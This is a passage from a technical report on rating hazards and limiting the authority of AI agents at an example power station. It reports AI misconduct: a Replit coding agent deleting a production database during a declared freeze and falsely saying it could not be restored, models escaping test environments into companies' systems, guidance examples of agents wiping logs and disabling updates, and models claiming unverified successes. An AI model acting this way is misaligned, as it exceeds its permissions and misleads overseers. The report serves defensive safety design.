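Ten days after the Florida outage, Hatch's Unit 2 shut down automatically from full power and stayed down for 48 hours. A software update to a computer on the plant's business network caused the shutdown, according to *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008). The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system, and the update was meant to synchronize data between the two machines. When the computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system as well.

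Krebs writes that the safety systems mistook missing data for a drop in the cooling water. However, the plant's notice to the regulator, in NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), says that the reactor did lose its feedwater. The water level fell about 1.5 metres below the instruments' zero mark, leaving more than 2 metres of water above the fuel, and emergency pumps restored it. The plant filed the notice the same day, while the cause was still under investigation. The two accounts could be reconciled if the reset data made the control system cut off the feedwater and the safety systems then responded correctly to a real loss.

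Company technicians had already discovered that the office and control networks could communicate in both directions, but they hadn't yet fixed the problem. The engineer who installed the update didn't know that it would synchronise the two machines. Afterwards, staff physically removed the connections.

Nobody would normally open a maintenance window on a reactor to update an office computer. The example site has the same weakness if function A reads the standby pump's status from the maintenance database. If an update leaves that field blank and function A's software treats a blank as "no known fault", it could lower the drum level while relying on a pump that has been taken apart. Any update to the database therefore needs its own maintenance window in the record, even though the database is in an office.

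### Outage review at the California ISO

Grid operators face the scheduling problem on a far larger scale. According to FRCC's list, 43 of the region's transmission lines were already out of service before the Florida fault, and FRCC's coordinators had seen no problem they couldn't manage. Somebody has to check that such outages are safe together. If three 400 MW lines supply a city that needs 380 MW, one company can take out a line for repair and the grid still meets the N-1 rule. But if a second company takes out another line the same day, a fault on the last line would cut the city off.

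The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which also coordinates reliability for much of the western US, now uses language-model agents to help manage outages. The most detailed account comes from the supplier, OATI. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that CAISO receives more than 500 new generation and 200 new transmission outage requests a day, and has about 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing each day's outages takes around 40 hours of staff time.

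Each night, one agent compares the next day's requests with past outages and flags anomalies. It handles more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. A third watches critical outages and raises an alert as conditions change. Others combine these jobs and start when an event triggers them. Human reviewers make the final decision and can see the evidence behind each recommendation.

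Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, cites a CAISO speaker at a conference panel as the source of the results. CAISO's own publications confirm the division of authority but not the speed. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a prototype that makes advisory suggestions and leaves the decision to the operators. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* still calls the project a pilot. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that CAISO was still working out in July 2025 how long a review took without the tool. Khuhro gives the 40 hours but no figure for the time staff spend now, so the saving is unclear.

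Neither company has published how many dangerous requests the agents miss, which is the more important gap. When asked about this, the panel recommended comparing the AI with older methods and having people review requests as a second check. That check is weaker if reviewers come to concentrate on the flagged requests. If the 40 hours cover the 700 or so new requests, reviewers have an average of about three and a half minutes for each, and they will probably spend the least time on the unflagged ones.

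CAISO's arrangement is still safer than the example site's in one respect. Its agents check requests that people wrote, so if they miss an error, the request is no worse than it was before the check. At the example site, Function E writes the orders itself and can add errors that no person would have made.

### A declared freeze that did not hold

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the production database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a planning-only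 mode for the agent.

Lemkin told the agent to observe a freeze but left it with credentials that let it break the freeze, like a tag without a padlock. This part of the case applies directly to industrial work. If function E's account can release work orders, an instruction not to release any during a maintenance window works only if the model obeys it. The site can instead suspend the account's permission to release them.

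The false report about restoring the data is also relevant here. An operator who asks an agent what it just changed may get a wrong answer at a critical time, so the operator should check the equipment and an independent log.

Other features of the case don't carry over to function E. The agent could reach the database in one step, while function E's orders pass through a planner and a technician, either of whom might catch a mistake. But Lemkin got the data back, while a burst boiler tube is physical damage that no backup can reverse. The case is also a single incident with a 2025 agent, so it shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often a current model would ignore a freeze.

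No comparable case in operational technology appears to have become public by early December 2026. The nearest are incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into several companies' systems as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, treated these as near-misses for infrastructure in POWER this year, although none involved a plant's control system.

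The lack of a public OT case is weak evidence of safety. Staff at the second Polish heat plant at first thought an attack was a contractor's mistake because maintenance was under way, and they could misread an agent's error the same way.

Simonovich also argues that owners will have to install security patches faster and more often, because AI can now find and exploit a weakness within minutes. If the example site goes from four patching windows a year to twelve, somebody will have three times as many chances to forget to restore a trip. Skipping patches is also risky, so it is better to make each window safer.

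### What the record of a window should hold

An entry's plant state field can be set to "maintenance", but it doesn't show whether pump 2A is disassembled on a given afternoon. The site therefore needs a live record of each maintenance window. The shift supervisor keeps this record in the permit system, where the agents can read it but not write to it. If they could write to it, function E could enter its own plan as fact, and function A would then act on it.

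The example below covers the bearing job, and all its details are assumed.

| Item | Example | What an agent does if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 09:10 on 14 April, when the operator isolated pump 2A | Treats the window as already open |
| End | Planned for 17:00 on 15 April. The window stays open until the supervisor signs the pump back into service. | Treats the window as still open, whatever the time |
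| Permits | One for the bearing and a linked one for the cooling line. Three people have locks on. | Treats people as inside the equipment, and neither starts it nor drafts an order to operate it |
| Bypasses | One of the two drum-level trip channels, from 10:00 to 11:00. An operator stands at the fuel shut-off. | Treats the protection as disabled and proposes nothing that relies on it |
| Unavailable equipment | Pump 2A | Counts no spare equipment as ready |
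| Readings under test | Drum-level transmitter B, from 10:00 to 11:00 | Uses no reading that a second instrument doesn't confirm |
| Changes to drawings | New cooling line, not yet drawn | Asks for a check at the equipment before drafting an isolation |

The end time needs the most care because jobs overrun. An agent that assumes a window closed at 17:00 might plan a start-up while the crew is still working. Only a person who has checked the equipment can close the window.

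The hazard record must also distinguish "none" from a blank field. An entry such as "No bypasses, checked by the shift supervisor at 09:00" records the result of a check, but an empty field could mean that nobody looked. If the software requires an entry, busy staff will probably type "none" to get past the screen, so it should accept "not checked" as an answer.

For most functions, the safe response to missing information is to stop. Function C can pass alarms to the operator unranked, and function E can keep its drafts without releasing them. But function A has to hand over to the ordinary control system, because the boiler still needs a setpoint. That system holds a setpoint that engineers have approved for running on one pump.

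If the supervisor forgets to close a window, this rule will keep the agents restricted for days, and somebody will be tempted to switch it off. Reviewing all open windows at each shift change would keep the restrictions short enough for people to tolerate.

### The entry for function E

The entry below covers an order that isolates the wrong pump, and all its details are assumed. The crew repairing pump 2A asks for an extra isolation, and the agent writes the order for 2B. Function E will need other entries, such as one for returning a pump to service while someone is still working on it.

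| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | E: planning maintenance (language model) |
| Path to the process | Work order → planner's approval → technician → breaker and valves of pump 2B |
| Plant state | Maintenance. The boiler is at full load, pump 2A is in pieces and pump 2B supplies all the feedwater. |
| Unsafe action | The agent writes an order to isolate pump 2B instead of 2A. Likely causes: similar labels; an out-of-date drawing; a record that wrongly shows 2A back in service; an instruction hidden in a service document. |
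| Consequence | The boiler loses all its feedwater, the low-level trip cuts off the fuel and the station loses up to 400 MW of output. If the trip fails or is in bypass, the boiler tubes overheat. They may burst and injure the maintenance crew and others nearby. |
| Time to harm | The order may wait for hours or days, which gives people time to find the mistake. Once the technician stops pump 2B: 1 min to the low-level trip, or 48 s if function A has lowered the setpoint. |
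| Safeguards | Independent: a mechanical key system that releases the isolation key for only one feedwater pump at a time. While 2A is isolated, nobody can get the key for 2B.<br>Independent: the low-level trip, if it has its own level sensors and is not in bypass.<br>Independent only if the technician compares the order with the permit and the label on the pump, and checks whether the pump is running: the technician's check on site.<br>Independent only if the planner uses the live window record and a current drawing: approval of the order.<br>Not independent: the maintenance database, which the agent can change.<br>Not available in this plant state: automatic start of the standby pump.<br>Too slow: an operator who notices the falling level and tries to get pump 2B running again. |

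## Rating the entries and setting limits on the agent's authority

Each of the five entries still needs a rating and an authority limit. The site needs the ratings to decide which hazards to deal with first, and the limits to decide what each agent may do.

### Why multiplying scores misleads

CISA uses NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Many companies apply it by scoring severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores, which can rank a frequent minor problem above a rare disaster.

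Suppose a needless shutdown costs $100,000 and happens about once a year, while a boiler burst costs $500 million and happens about once in 1,000 years. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives the shutdown a score of 2 × 4 = 8 and the burst a score of 5 × 1 = 5. The burst gets the lower score even though it costs $500,000 a year on average, five times as much as the shutdowns. This happens because each step on such a scale usually represents a factor of ten or more but raises the rating by only one.

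Multiplying the real figures would avoid this error but leave two problems. Nobody has a good estimate of how often a new agent will make a rare mistake. An average cost also gives the same weight to many small repair bills as to one accident that kills ten people.

### A rating procedure

The procedure below rates severity first, and no later step can lower that rating. The writers score each entry's worst realistic outcome on four scales, assuming every safeguard has failed. The scales here are assumptions, and a real site would set its own.

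| Score | People | Supply | Environment | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First aid | Station loses output for less than a day | Spill stays on site | Repair takes days |
| 2 | Injury with full recovery | Station loses output for longer | Release breaks a permit | Repair takes weeks |
| 3 | Permanent injury or one death | A town loses power | Lasting damage near the site | Boiler or turbine out for months |
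| 4 | Several deaths | A region loses power | Lasting damage over a wide area | Owner has to rebuild the station |

1. Severity. Keep the highest of the four scores. An average would turn a hazard that scores 4 for people and 1 for everything else into a 1.75. A score of 1 starts the rating at low, 2 or 3 at medium, and 4 at high.
2. Likelihood. Decide whether the agent would take the unsafe action at least once a year. If so, the action is frequent.
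3. Time to harm. Decide whether the harm would arrive before a person could notice and respond. If so, it is fast.
4. Reversibility. Judge whether the consequence, not the command, is reversible. If the action is frequent, the harm fast or the consequence irreversible, and at least two of these apply, raise the rating by one grade.
5. Independent safeguards. Count only those that work in the plant state named in the entry. If there are fewer than two, raise the rating by another grade, up to the top grade, extreme.

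Likelihood is the least reliable of these judgements. If an agent has run for T years without making a particular mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T a year, at 95% confidence. It therefore takes about three years without the mistake to show that it happens less than once a year, and the count restarts with each new model version. None of the site's agents has run that long on its current version, so all five unsafe actions count as frequent.

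### Ratings and limits for the five functions

Three rules determine the authority limit for each entry. An agent may act alone only if an independent device blocks the unsafe action or slows it enough to make it harmless. Without such a device, a person must approve each action and have the time and separate information needed to check it. No agent gets more authority than its job requires, so a language model that drafts requests may not carry them out.

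The table assumes that the site has installed the safeguards listed in the entries.

| Function and hazard | Severity | Fast? | Irreversible? | Independent safeguards | Rating | Authority limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lowers the drum level with one pump available | 3 (people) | Yes | Yes | 2 | High | Act within fixed limits. The control system blocks a lower level unless the standby pump is ready. |
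| B: switches the battery with 29 others | 4 (supply) | Yes | Mostly not | 2 | Extreme | Act within fixed limits, at no more than 10 MW a minute for commercial changes |
| C: requests a mistaken bypass | 4 (people) | Yes | Yes | 2 | Extreme | Advise. Each bypass request needs a technician's reading from the drum's own gauge. |
| D: sends a command to the turbine | 4 (people) | Yes | Yes | 3 | Extreme | Read, through the one-way link |
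| E: isolates the wrong pump | 3 (people) | Not until the technician acts | Yes | 2 | High | Act after approval. Advise only while either feedwater pump is out of service. |

Function A has two safeguards in the control system, but they count as one, as they would in a layer of protection analysis. Function E's count would drop to one safeguard, and its rating would rise to extreme, while the low-level trip is in bypass.

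Function B can still act alone, even though it has the highest rating, because an operator asked for approval couldn't stop thirty batteries in two seconds. Instead, a limit in the battery controller makes a sudden swing by this battery impossible. Function E has a lower rating but loses some of its freedom to act alone. Its orders wait for hours, so approval is useful as long as the planner has a correct drawing. During pump work the drawing may be wrong, so a person has to write and release the isolation order.

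### The ISA working group's bright line

Suppliers of control systems have proposed a simpler way to set limits. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, the April 2025 briefing which describes the overloaded charging feeder, came from a working group hosted by the International Society of Automation (ISA). The group wanted a "bright line" beyond which generative AI, such as a language model, may not act on its own. The group was more lenient toward other machine learning, such as a trained control policy.

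| Criticality of the system under control | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, with extreme consequences: nuclear safety-related systems, CIP-002 high-impact systems | Guides the operator, for instance in conversation. A person decides. No autonomous action. | May take control in place of the operator, including in advanced safety instrumented systems |
| Medium, with moderate consequences: CIP-002 medium-impact systems | Suggests specific actions. A person decides which to carry out. | May carry out actions autonomously |
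| Lowest: CIP-002 low-impact systems | May act as a virtual assistant and take limited autonomous actions | May act with full autonomy |

The briefing uses the term "command broker" for the operator who chooses a course of action based on what the process shows. It also calls for extensive testing of generative AI at every level and, at the upper two levels, for trials in which specialists attack both kinds of AI to find their weaknesses.

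The group put its cutoff between the highest and medium levels. But a person also makes the decision at the medium level, so in practice a generative agent may act alone only at the lowest level.

The briefing says it is not an official ISA position. Most participants worked for suppliers, including ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, though NERC and Idaho National Laboratory also took part. The suppliers have a commercial interest in a rule that permits machine learning in the most critical systems. But they also accepted a restriction on generative AI, even though many of their customers want to buy it.

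The example site is low-impact under CIP-002, so it would be in the lowest row, and functions C and E could take limited actions on their own even though a mistake by either could injure or kill people at the site. CIP-002 measures a site's importance to the grid, so authority limits based on it would not account for the risk to staff.

### Whether predictability is the right test

The working group draws this line because it thinks machine learning can be deterministic and generative AI can't. It therefore puts more trust in tests of machine learning.

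Predictable equipment can still be dangerous. Swelling water in a boiler drum can make a simple level controller respond wrongly every time. In the briefing's feeder case, the wrong forecast came from a support vector machine, a conventional type of machine learning model that, once trained, always gives the same forecast for the same data. Under the group's table, such a system could have set the charging limit with nobody involved. Predictability also worsens function B's hazard, because it helps the thirty batteries switch together.

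Determinism also helps less with testing than it seems to. If a policy reads 20 sensors and each can show 100 values, there are 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, so engineers can test only a tiny sample whether or not the policy is deterministic. Determinism does let them reproduce a fault and check that they have fixed it, but they lose that ability if the model keeps learning in service, a possibility the briefing mentions.

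Regulators have already accepted equipment that nobody can fully verify. According to the briefing, US nuclear plants had replaced circuit boards in safety-related systems with small computers by the early 2010s. The computers' software had well over 20,000 lines, and some engineers regard 20,000 lines as the upper limit for formal proof. Owners offered performance tests instead, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the upgrades.

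An unpredictable controller, however, can be safe inside fixed limits. Suppose the site replaced function A with a program that picked a new drum-level setpoint at random every minute, and the control system rejected any setpoint outside 490 to 510 mm. The boiler would run badly, but the program couldn't empty the drum as long as every setpoint in that range was safe. Engineers would have to test the limit but not the program.

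That condition is hard to meet because 490 mm may be safe with two pumps and unsafe with one, so the limits have to change with the plant state. Limits are also much easier to write for a number than for a work order. Nobody can list every dangerous sentence, so function E's best safeguard is a mechanical key at the pump rather than a filter on its text.

Whether an agent is deterministic matters less than whether an external safeguard, simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly, restricts what reaches the equipment. The group's distinction is still a useful rough guide, because a language model can usually do more kinds of things than a control policy and is harder to restrict.

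### The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT

CISA and its eight partner agencies built their guidance around four principles. Owners should understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the particular OT use, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Under the second principle, they should check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing a more complex one. In Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, for example, a fixed table of rules protected the plant as well as the best language model did.

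The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible facts. Function C's limit formally complies with this warning because the shift supervisor decides about the bypass. The separate gauge reading is meant to ensure that the supervisor also makes the decision in practice.

The guidance is stricter than the bright line about trained controllers. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and it makes no exception for deterministic models. It warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice. The guidance does not ban such control, and its example uses include load balancing by small models inside controllers. Functions A and B can fit within the guidance, but their owner has to justify them.

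The agencies want a way to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set safety and performance thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI. They should also plan how to bypass or replace it, and add the new kinds of failure it introduces to their safety procedures.

Manual control is a weaker fallback if nobody practises it, and CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode manual skills. If function A runs the boiler for 99% of the year, crews run it by hand for about 88 hours. With an assumed five crews, each gets less than 18 hours, some of which may come during emergencies. The site could switch function A off for a planned shift each month to give the crews regular practice in calm conditions. CISA also suggests training staff to check AI output in other ways, including with their own senses.

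### The May 2026 guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released guidance specifically on agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), mainly concerns agents built on language models, so it applies more to functions C, D and E than to A and B. It advises organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. It also advises organisations to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of automating it.

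The guidance illustrates the danger of broad access with an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which destroys the record of what happened. In another example, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running disables security updates because they require a restart.

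Several of the recommendations match the rating procedure:

- Owners should classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards accordingly.
- System designers or operators decide which actions need a person's approval. The agent does not.
- High-impact actions need approval in advance.
- Hard constraints, such as lists of forbidden actions, must be ones the agent can't override.
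- Owners should increase autonomy in stages, and reduce it again if the agent fails.

The agencies also propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. But in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, a second call to the same weak model made the results worse, so a site should count agreement between agents as a safeguard only if the agents use different models and different data.

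The guidance also recommends that, by default, an agent in an uncertain situation should stop and refer the matter to a person. Function E can do this, but function A first has to hand over to the ordinary control system, so the recommendation needs adapting for a power station. The guidance addresses IT environments and refers readers to the December document on governing AI in OT.

A strict reading of the advice on low-risk tasks would stop function C from drafting bypass requests. The table's limit is more permissive, and the site can defend it only if a technician reads the gauge every time. If that check becomes unreliable, function C should be restricted to the read level, where it can fetch a transmitter's history while a person writes the request. In August, after an incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the position the agencies took in May and again recommended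 that people review, approve and monitor what agents do.

### How many errors approval lets through

Both documents rely heavily on human approval, so its limits matter. Suppose an agent prepares 500 items for review each night, 1% are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. The reviewers then catch four of the five errors and miss one every night, or 365 a year. One reviewer who spends a minute on each item needs more than eight hours to check all 500.

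Most errors are harmless, so we assume that only one of the five each night is dangerous. The table compares three ways to organise the work, and all its figures are assumed.

| Arrangement | Errors that get through | Dangerous errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 500 items, catching 80% of errors | 1 a night | 1 every 5 nights |
| Review only the 50 items that affect critical equipment, catching 95% | About 4 a night | 1 every 20 nights |
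| Review all 500, then run an independent software check that catches 90% of what is left | 1 every 10 nights | 1 every 50 nights |

The second arrangement lets more errors through in total but fewer dangerous ones, because reviewers have ten minutes for each item instead of one. It works only if the 50 items include all the dangerous ones. The site can select them with a fixed rule, such as reviewing any order that mentions a feedwater pump, a trip or a relief valve. The rule should take the equipment's tag number from the order and look it up in a list that the agent can't edit. The rule will still miss an order whose tag number is wrong.

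Selecting items with another model is less reliable. If that model flags 90% of the wrong items and 5% of the correct ones, it flags about 29 items a night, of which only four or five are wrong. When six out of seven flags are false, reviewers may stop taking the flags seriously. CISA similarly advises owners to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

An independent check gives the best result in the table, but the calculation assumes that the software and the reviewers miss different errors. If half the errors that reviewers miss come from an outdated drawing, and the software uses the same drawing, it will miss those too. About one error would then get through every two nights instead of every ten.

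Hard limits don't depend on anyone's attention. With the mechanical key system, the technician can't get the key even if a wrong order for pump 2B passes every review. Such a limit prevents only the action its designers thought of, so the site still needs review, but reviewers can concentrate on errors that no device can block. The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which is another reason not to rely on reviewers alone.

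### Keeping agents out, or letting them close the loop

Some specialists would keep agents away from grid control entirely. Tom Alrich, who writes about NERC's security standards, makes this case in *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, a February 2026 post on Energy Central. He argues that people accept a risky technology if they can assess the risk before using it and if they trust the supplier to fix serious faults, or at least to report those it can't fix. Alrich thinks language models fail both conditions. Nobody can read the relationships a model has learned, so nobody can audit it. A supplier can block one bad behaviour, but can't be sure the same problem won't return in a slightly different form.

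Alrich therefore opposes any change to NERC's standards that would let an agent qualify for access to grid control systems the way a vetted and trained employee does. An agent that could switch off a power line in an emergency might invent the emergency, and Alrich says there must be complete certainty that it won't.

No person or device offers that certainty. The example site's high-pressure trip fails about once in 200 demands, and an engineer caused the Florida outage of 2008. It is more useful to compare the agent's failure rate with that of whatever it would replace. Alrich's argument about repairs is stronger. When a relay fails, technicians can usually find the faulty part and replace it, but retraining a model may fix one fault and introduce another.

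Alrich accepts letting a language model advise an authorised person, partly because, in Alrich's view, the advice doesn't affect the grid within the 15 minutes that NERC's rules cover. This is too optimistic, since a badly ranked alarm can do harm within minutes.

One reason to give agents autonomy is that operators are too slow for many adjustments. Another is that operators can't spend all day making small changes to save fuel. The agents at the Fadhili gas plant have reportedly saved energy and chemicals by making such changes themselves. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* says that machine-learning systems at nuclear plants already adjust feedwater flow and can trip the plant without an operator. It also describes how AI could run a microgrid, a small local power network, by adjusting its voltage and current to meet targets that people set.

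The briefing also includes a fictional account of how autonomy might spread. Grid operators find AI tools helpful, come to depend on them, and eventually let them operate breakers because the tools are faster and make fewer mistakes. Each step seems reasonable. But the operators are judging the tools mostly by how they perform on ordinary days, and they may have lost the skill to take over by the time an unusual one arrives.

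The need for speed only partly justifies using agents, because fixed rules can handle the fastest actions and people have time for the slowest ones. Agents are most useful in between, for frequent adjustments where a better choice saves money and a limit can keep a bad one from doing much damage. Functions A and B fit this description, but Alrich's position is right for opening breakers and bypassing trips, where one wrong action can do all the damage at once.

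### When the EU AI Act applies

In the European Union, the AI Act will also affect these decisions, because it sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including rules on training data, technical documentation and quality management. An AI system counts as high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

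These duties will apply from 2 December 2027. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates that don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

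The same regulation changed the definition of a safety component. The definition now covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers them. It excludes systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on these rules in May, before the amendment became law. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the draft adds the condition that a member state must have designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software would fall outside this category at a plant whose operator lacks that designation. The draft classifies a system that detects anomalies to monitor grid stability as high-risk, but not one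 that forecasts electricity demand if other equipment handles the core safety functions.

If the example site were in the EU and its owner were a designated critical entity, function A would be hard to classify. It optimises fuel use, which suggests that the exclusion applies, but boiler tubes could burst if both function A and the low-level trip failed. The draft places a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines outside the high-risk class where existing safety systems still work independently. The owner could argue that the low-level trip puts function A in the same position. The opposite reading is also possible, because the test in the amended law is whether a failure "would endanger" people, and the law doesn't specify whether other safeguards count.

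Function C is more likely to be high-risk if its provider intends the alarm sorting to warn of physical danger. The supervisor's approval would not change this. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends only on the system's intended purpose. Another firm, Arthur Cox, notes that the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Splitting a job among several agents would therefore not avoid the rules.

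The European Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change. It doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

Owners also have a reason to install systems early. A high-risk system in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. An owner could install function C in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years. Replacing its language model might count as a significant change, so the owner would need to know about each new version for legal reasons as well as for safety.

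## Testing the entries and keeping them current

The ratings and limits assume that function A usually behaves as its engineers expect, and that the control system stops it when it doesn't. The site has to test both assumptions and repeat the tests when the agent or the plant changes.

### Five stages of testing

CISA advises owners to begin on equipment built for testing, move to more realistic set-ups that include real hardware, and only then test in production. The table divides this into five stages for function A. The results that would prevent moving to the next stage are assumptions.

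| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Result that stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | What the agent would have done with real readings | How the boiler would have responded | The agent lowers the drum level while only one feedwater pump is available |
| Simulator | How a mistake develops, including one that wrecks the boiler | Anything the simulator leaves out | The same, or a drum level outside its safe range |
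| Real controllers joined to a simulated process | Delays, wrong units, swapped signals, safeguards that don't act | Sticking valves and fouled pipes | The control system accepts a setpoint it should block, or fails to take over from the agent |
| Silent running beside operators | Stale data and conditions that nobody simulated | The effects of the agent's own actions | A proposal that operators consider unsafe and engineers can't explain |
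| Limited authority | How the plant and its crew respond to the agent | Events too rare to occur during the trial | A trip or a blocked request that the agent caused |

After a failure, the team fixes the cause and returns to the earliest stage the fix affects. For a retrained model, that stage is the replay.

A replay is reliable only until the agent and the operator first disagree. If the operator held the boiler level at 500 mm and the agent would have chosen 490 mm, every later reading comes from a boiler held at 500 mm. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied this problem with language-model agents working on a computer, to predict the effect of a safety gate that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try again. They couldn't decide whether to adopt either of two such gates from a log of 7,200 runs, because it contained no refusals. They then reran only the runs in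 which a gate would have refused something, starting from saved copies of the computer's state, and could decide on both gates with half the agent calls that a live test would have needed. A power station can do something similar by starting its simulator from the plant's recorded state at the moment of disagreement.

Pump failures and false readings are best tested in the simulator, preferably with the site's own alarm and trip records. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that the fault-recovery scenarios in their 2025 study were abstract diagrams and didn't come from plant data or interlock events, so the results may not carry over to a real plant.

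In the third stage, testers also need to check the test equipment. Before each of their experiments with real controllers, Zhou and colleagues checked that simulated sensor values reached the controller, that its commands changed the simulated process, and that the process stayed stable when nobody intervened. They repeated these checks after any change that could affect the results, whether to the controller's program, the process model or the connection between them.

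Engineers should take test results from an instrument rather than from the agent's report. In *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026), giving language-model agents access to real radio hardware raised the share of tasks they completed from 54% to 79%, but the smaller models often reported successes they had not verified.

### From simulator to control at ENEOS

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, took a reinforcement-learning agent through most of these stages at a distillation tower where operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the agent's supplier, Yokogawa, describes the process. The team trained the agent in a simulator built from plant data, and trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Operators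 then spent six months reading its recommendations and typing the ones they accepted into the control system.

This differs from silent running because some of the agent's advice was applied to the plant. It shows how the plant responds, but operators who have seen the advice can no longer give an independent opinion. The example site could start with silent running and then let operators enter the agent's recommendations.

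In January 2022 the agent took direct control for 35 days, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks active. Nobody had to take over, and the product stayed within specification. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* quotes a member of the production team who received several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the agent, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. A phone call would take too long at a boiler that can lose its reserve of water in a minute. The example site should write down the stop conditions beforehand and let any operator stop the agent when one is met.

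The agent's authority can then grow gradually. In POWER's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes*, a director at Schneider Electric recommends having the agent only advise at first, then handing over one control loop at a time. Function A might begin with setpoints between 495 and 505 mm.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, engineers set this chance to 5%:

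(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound, and it requires the same number of clean trials as for a safety function, about 300 for a rate of 1 in 100 and 3,000 for 1 in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure for 1 in 100 as 299.

Pilot tests are usually much smaller. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule to plan tests of language-model agents that reconfigure computer networks. Its pilot had between 4 and 20 runs for each way of connecting the agent, and no run damaged another customer's service. Even 20 runs without such damage are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

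A failure doesn't have to end the count, but it makes the claim more expensive. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the number of trials needed to show, with 90% confidence, that a reinforcement-learning policy fails less than 5% of the time:

| Failures seen | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 3 | 132 |

The team has to choose the number of trials in advance. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good enough, it gives itself many chances to pass, so the real confidence is lower than the stated confidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that stays valid however often the team checks it.

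Their bound applies to the chance that the next run produces a new kind of failure. A classic estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 300 test orders from function E contained three kinds of mistake that each occurred once, the next order would have about a 1% chance of containing a new kind. This estimate is useful for language models because their mistakes vary so much. But it doesn't measure how serious a new kind of mistake would be, and one that hasn't appeared in testing might isolate the wrong pump.

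Clean results are also weak evidence about very rare failures. In Kaur's example, 520 clean trials barely distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would end up only about 56% confident in the lower one.

The rule that blocks function A from lowering the drum level needs far fewer trials, because it depends on three yes-or-no questions: whether the boiler is at full load, whether the standby pump is ready and whether the new setpoint is lower. Engineers can test all eight combinations.

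### What counts as a trial

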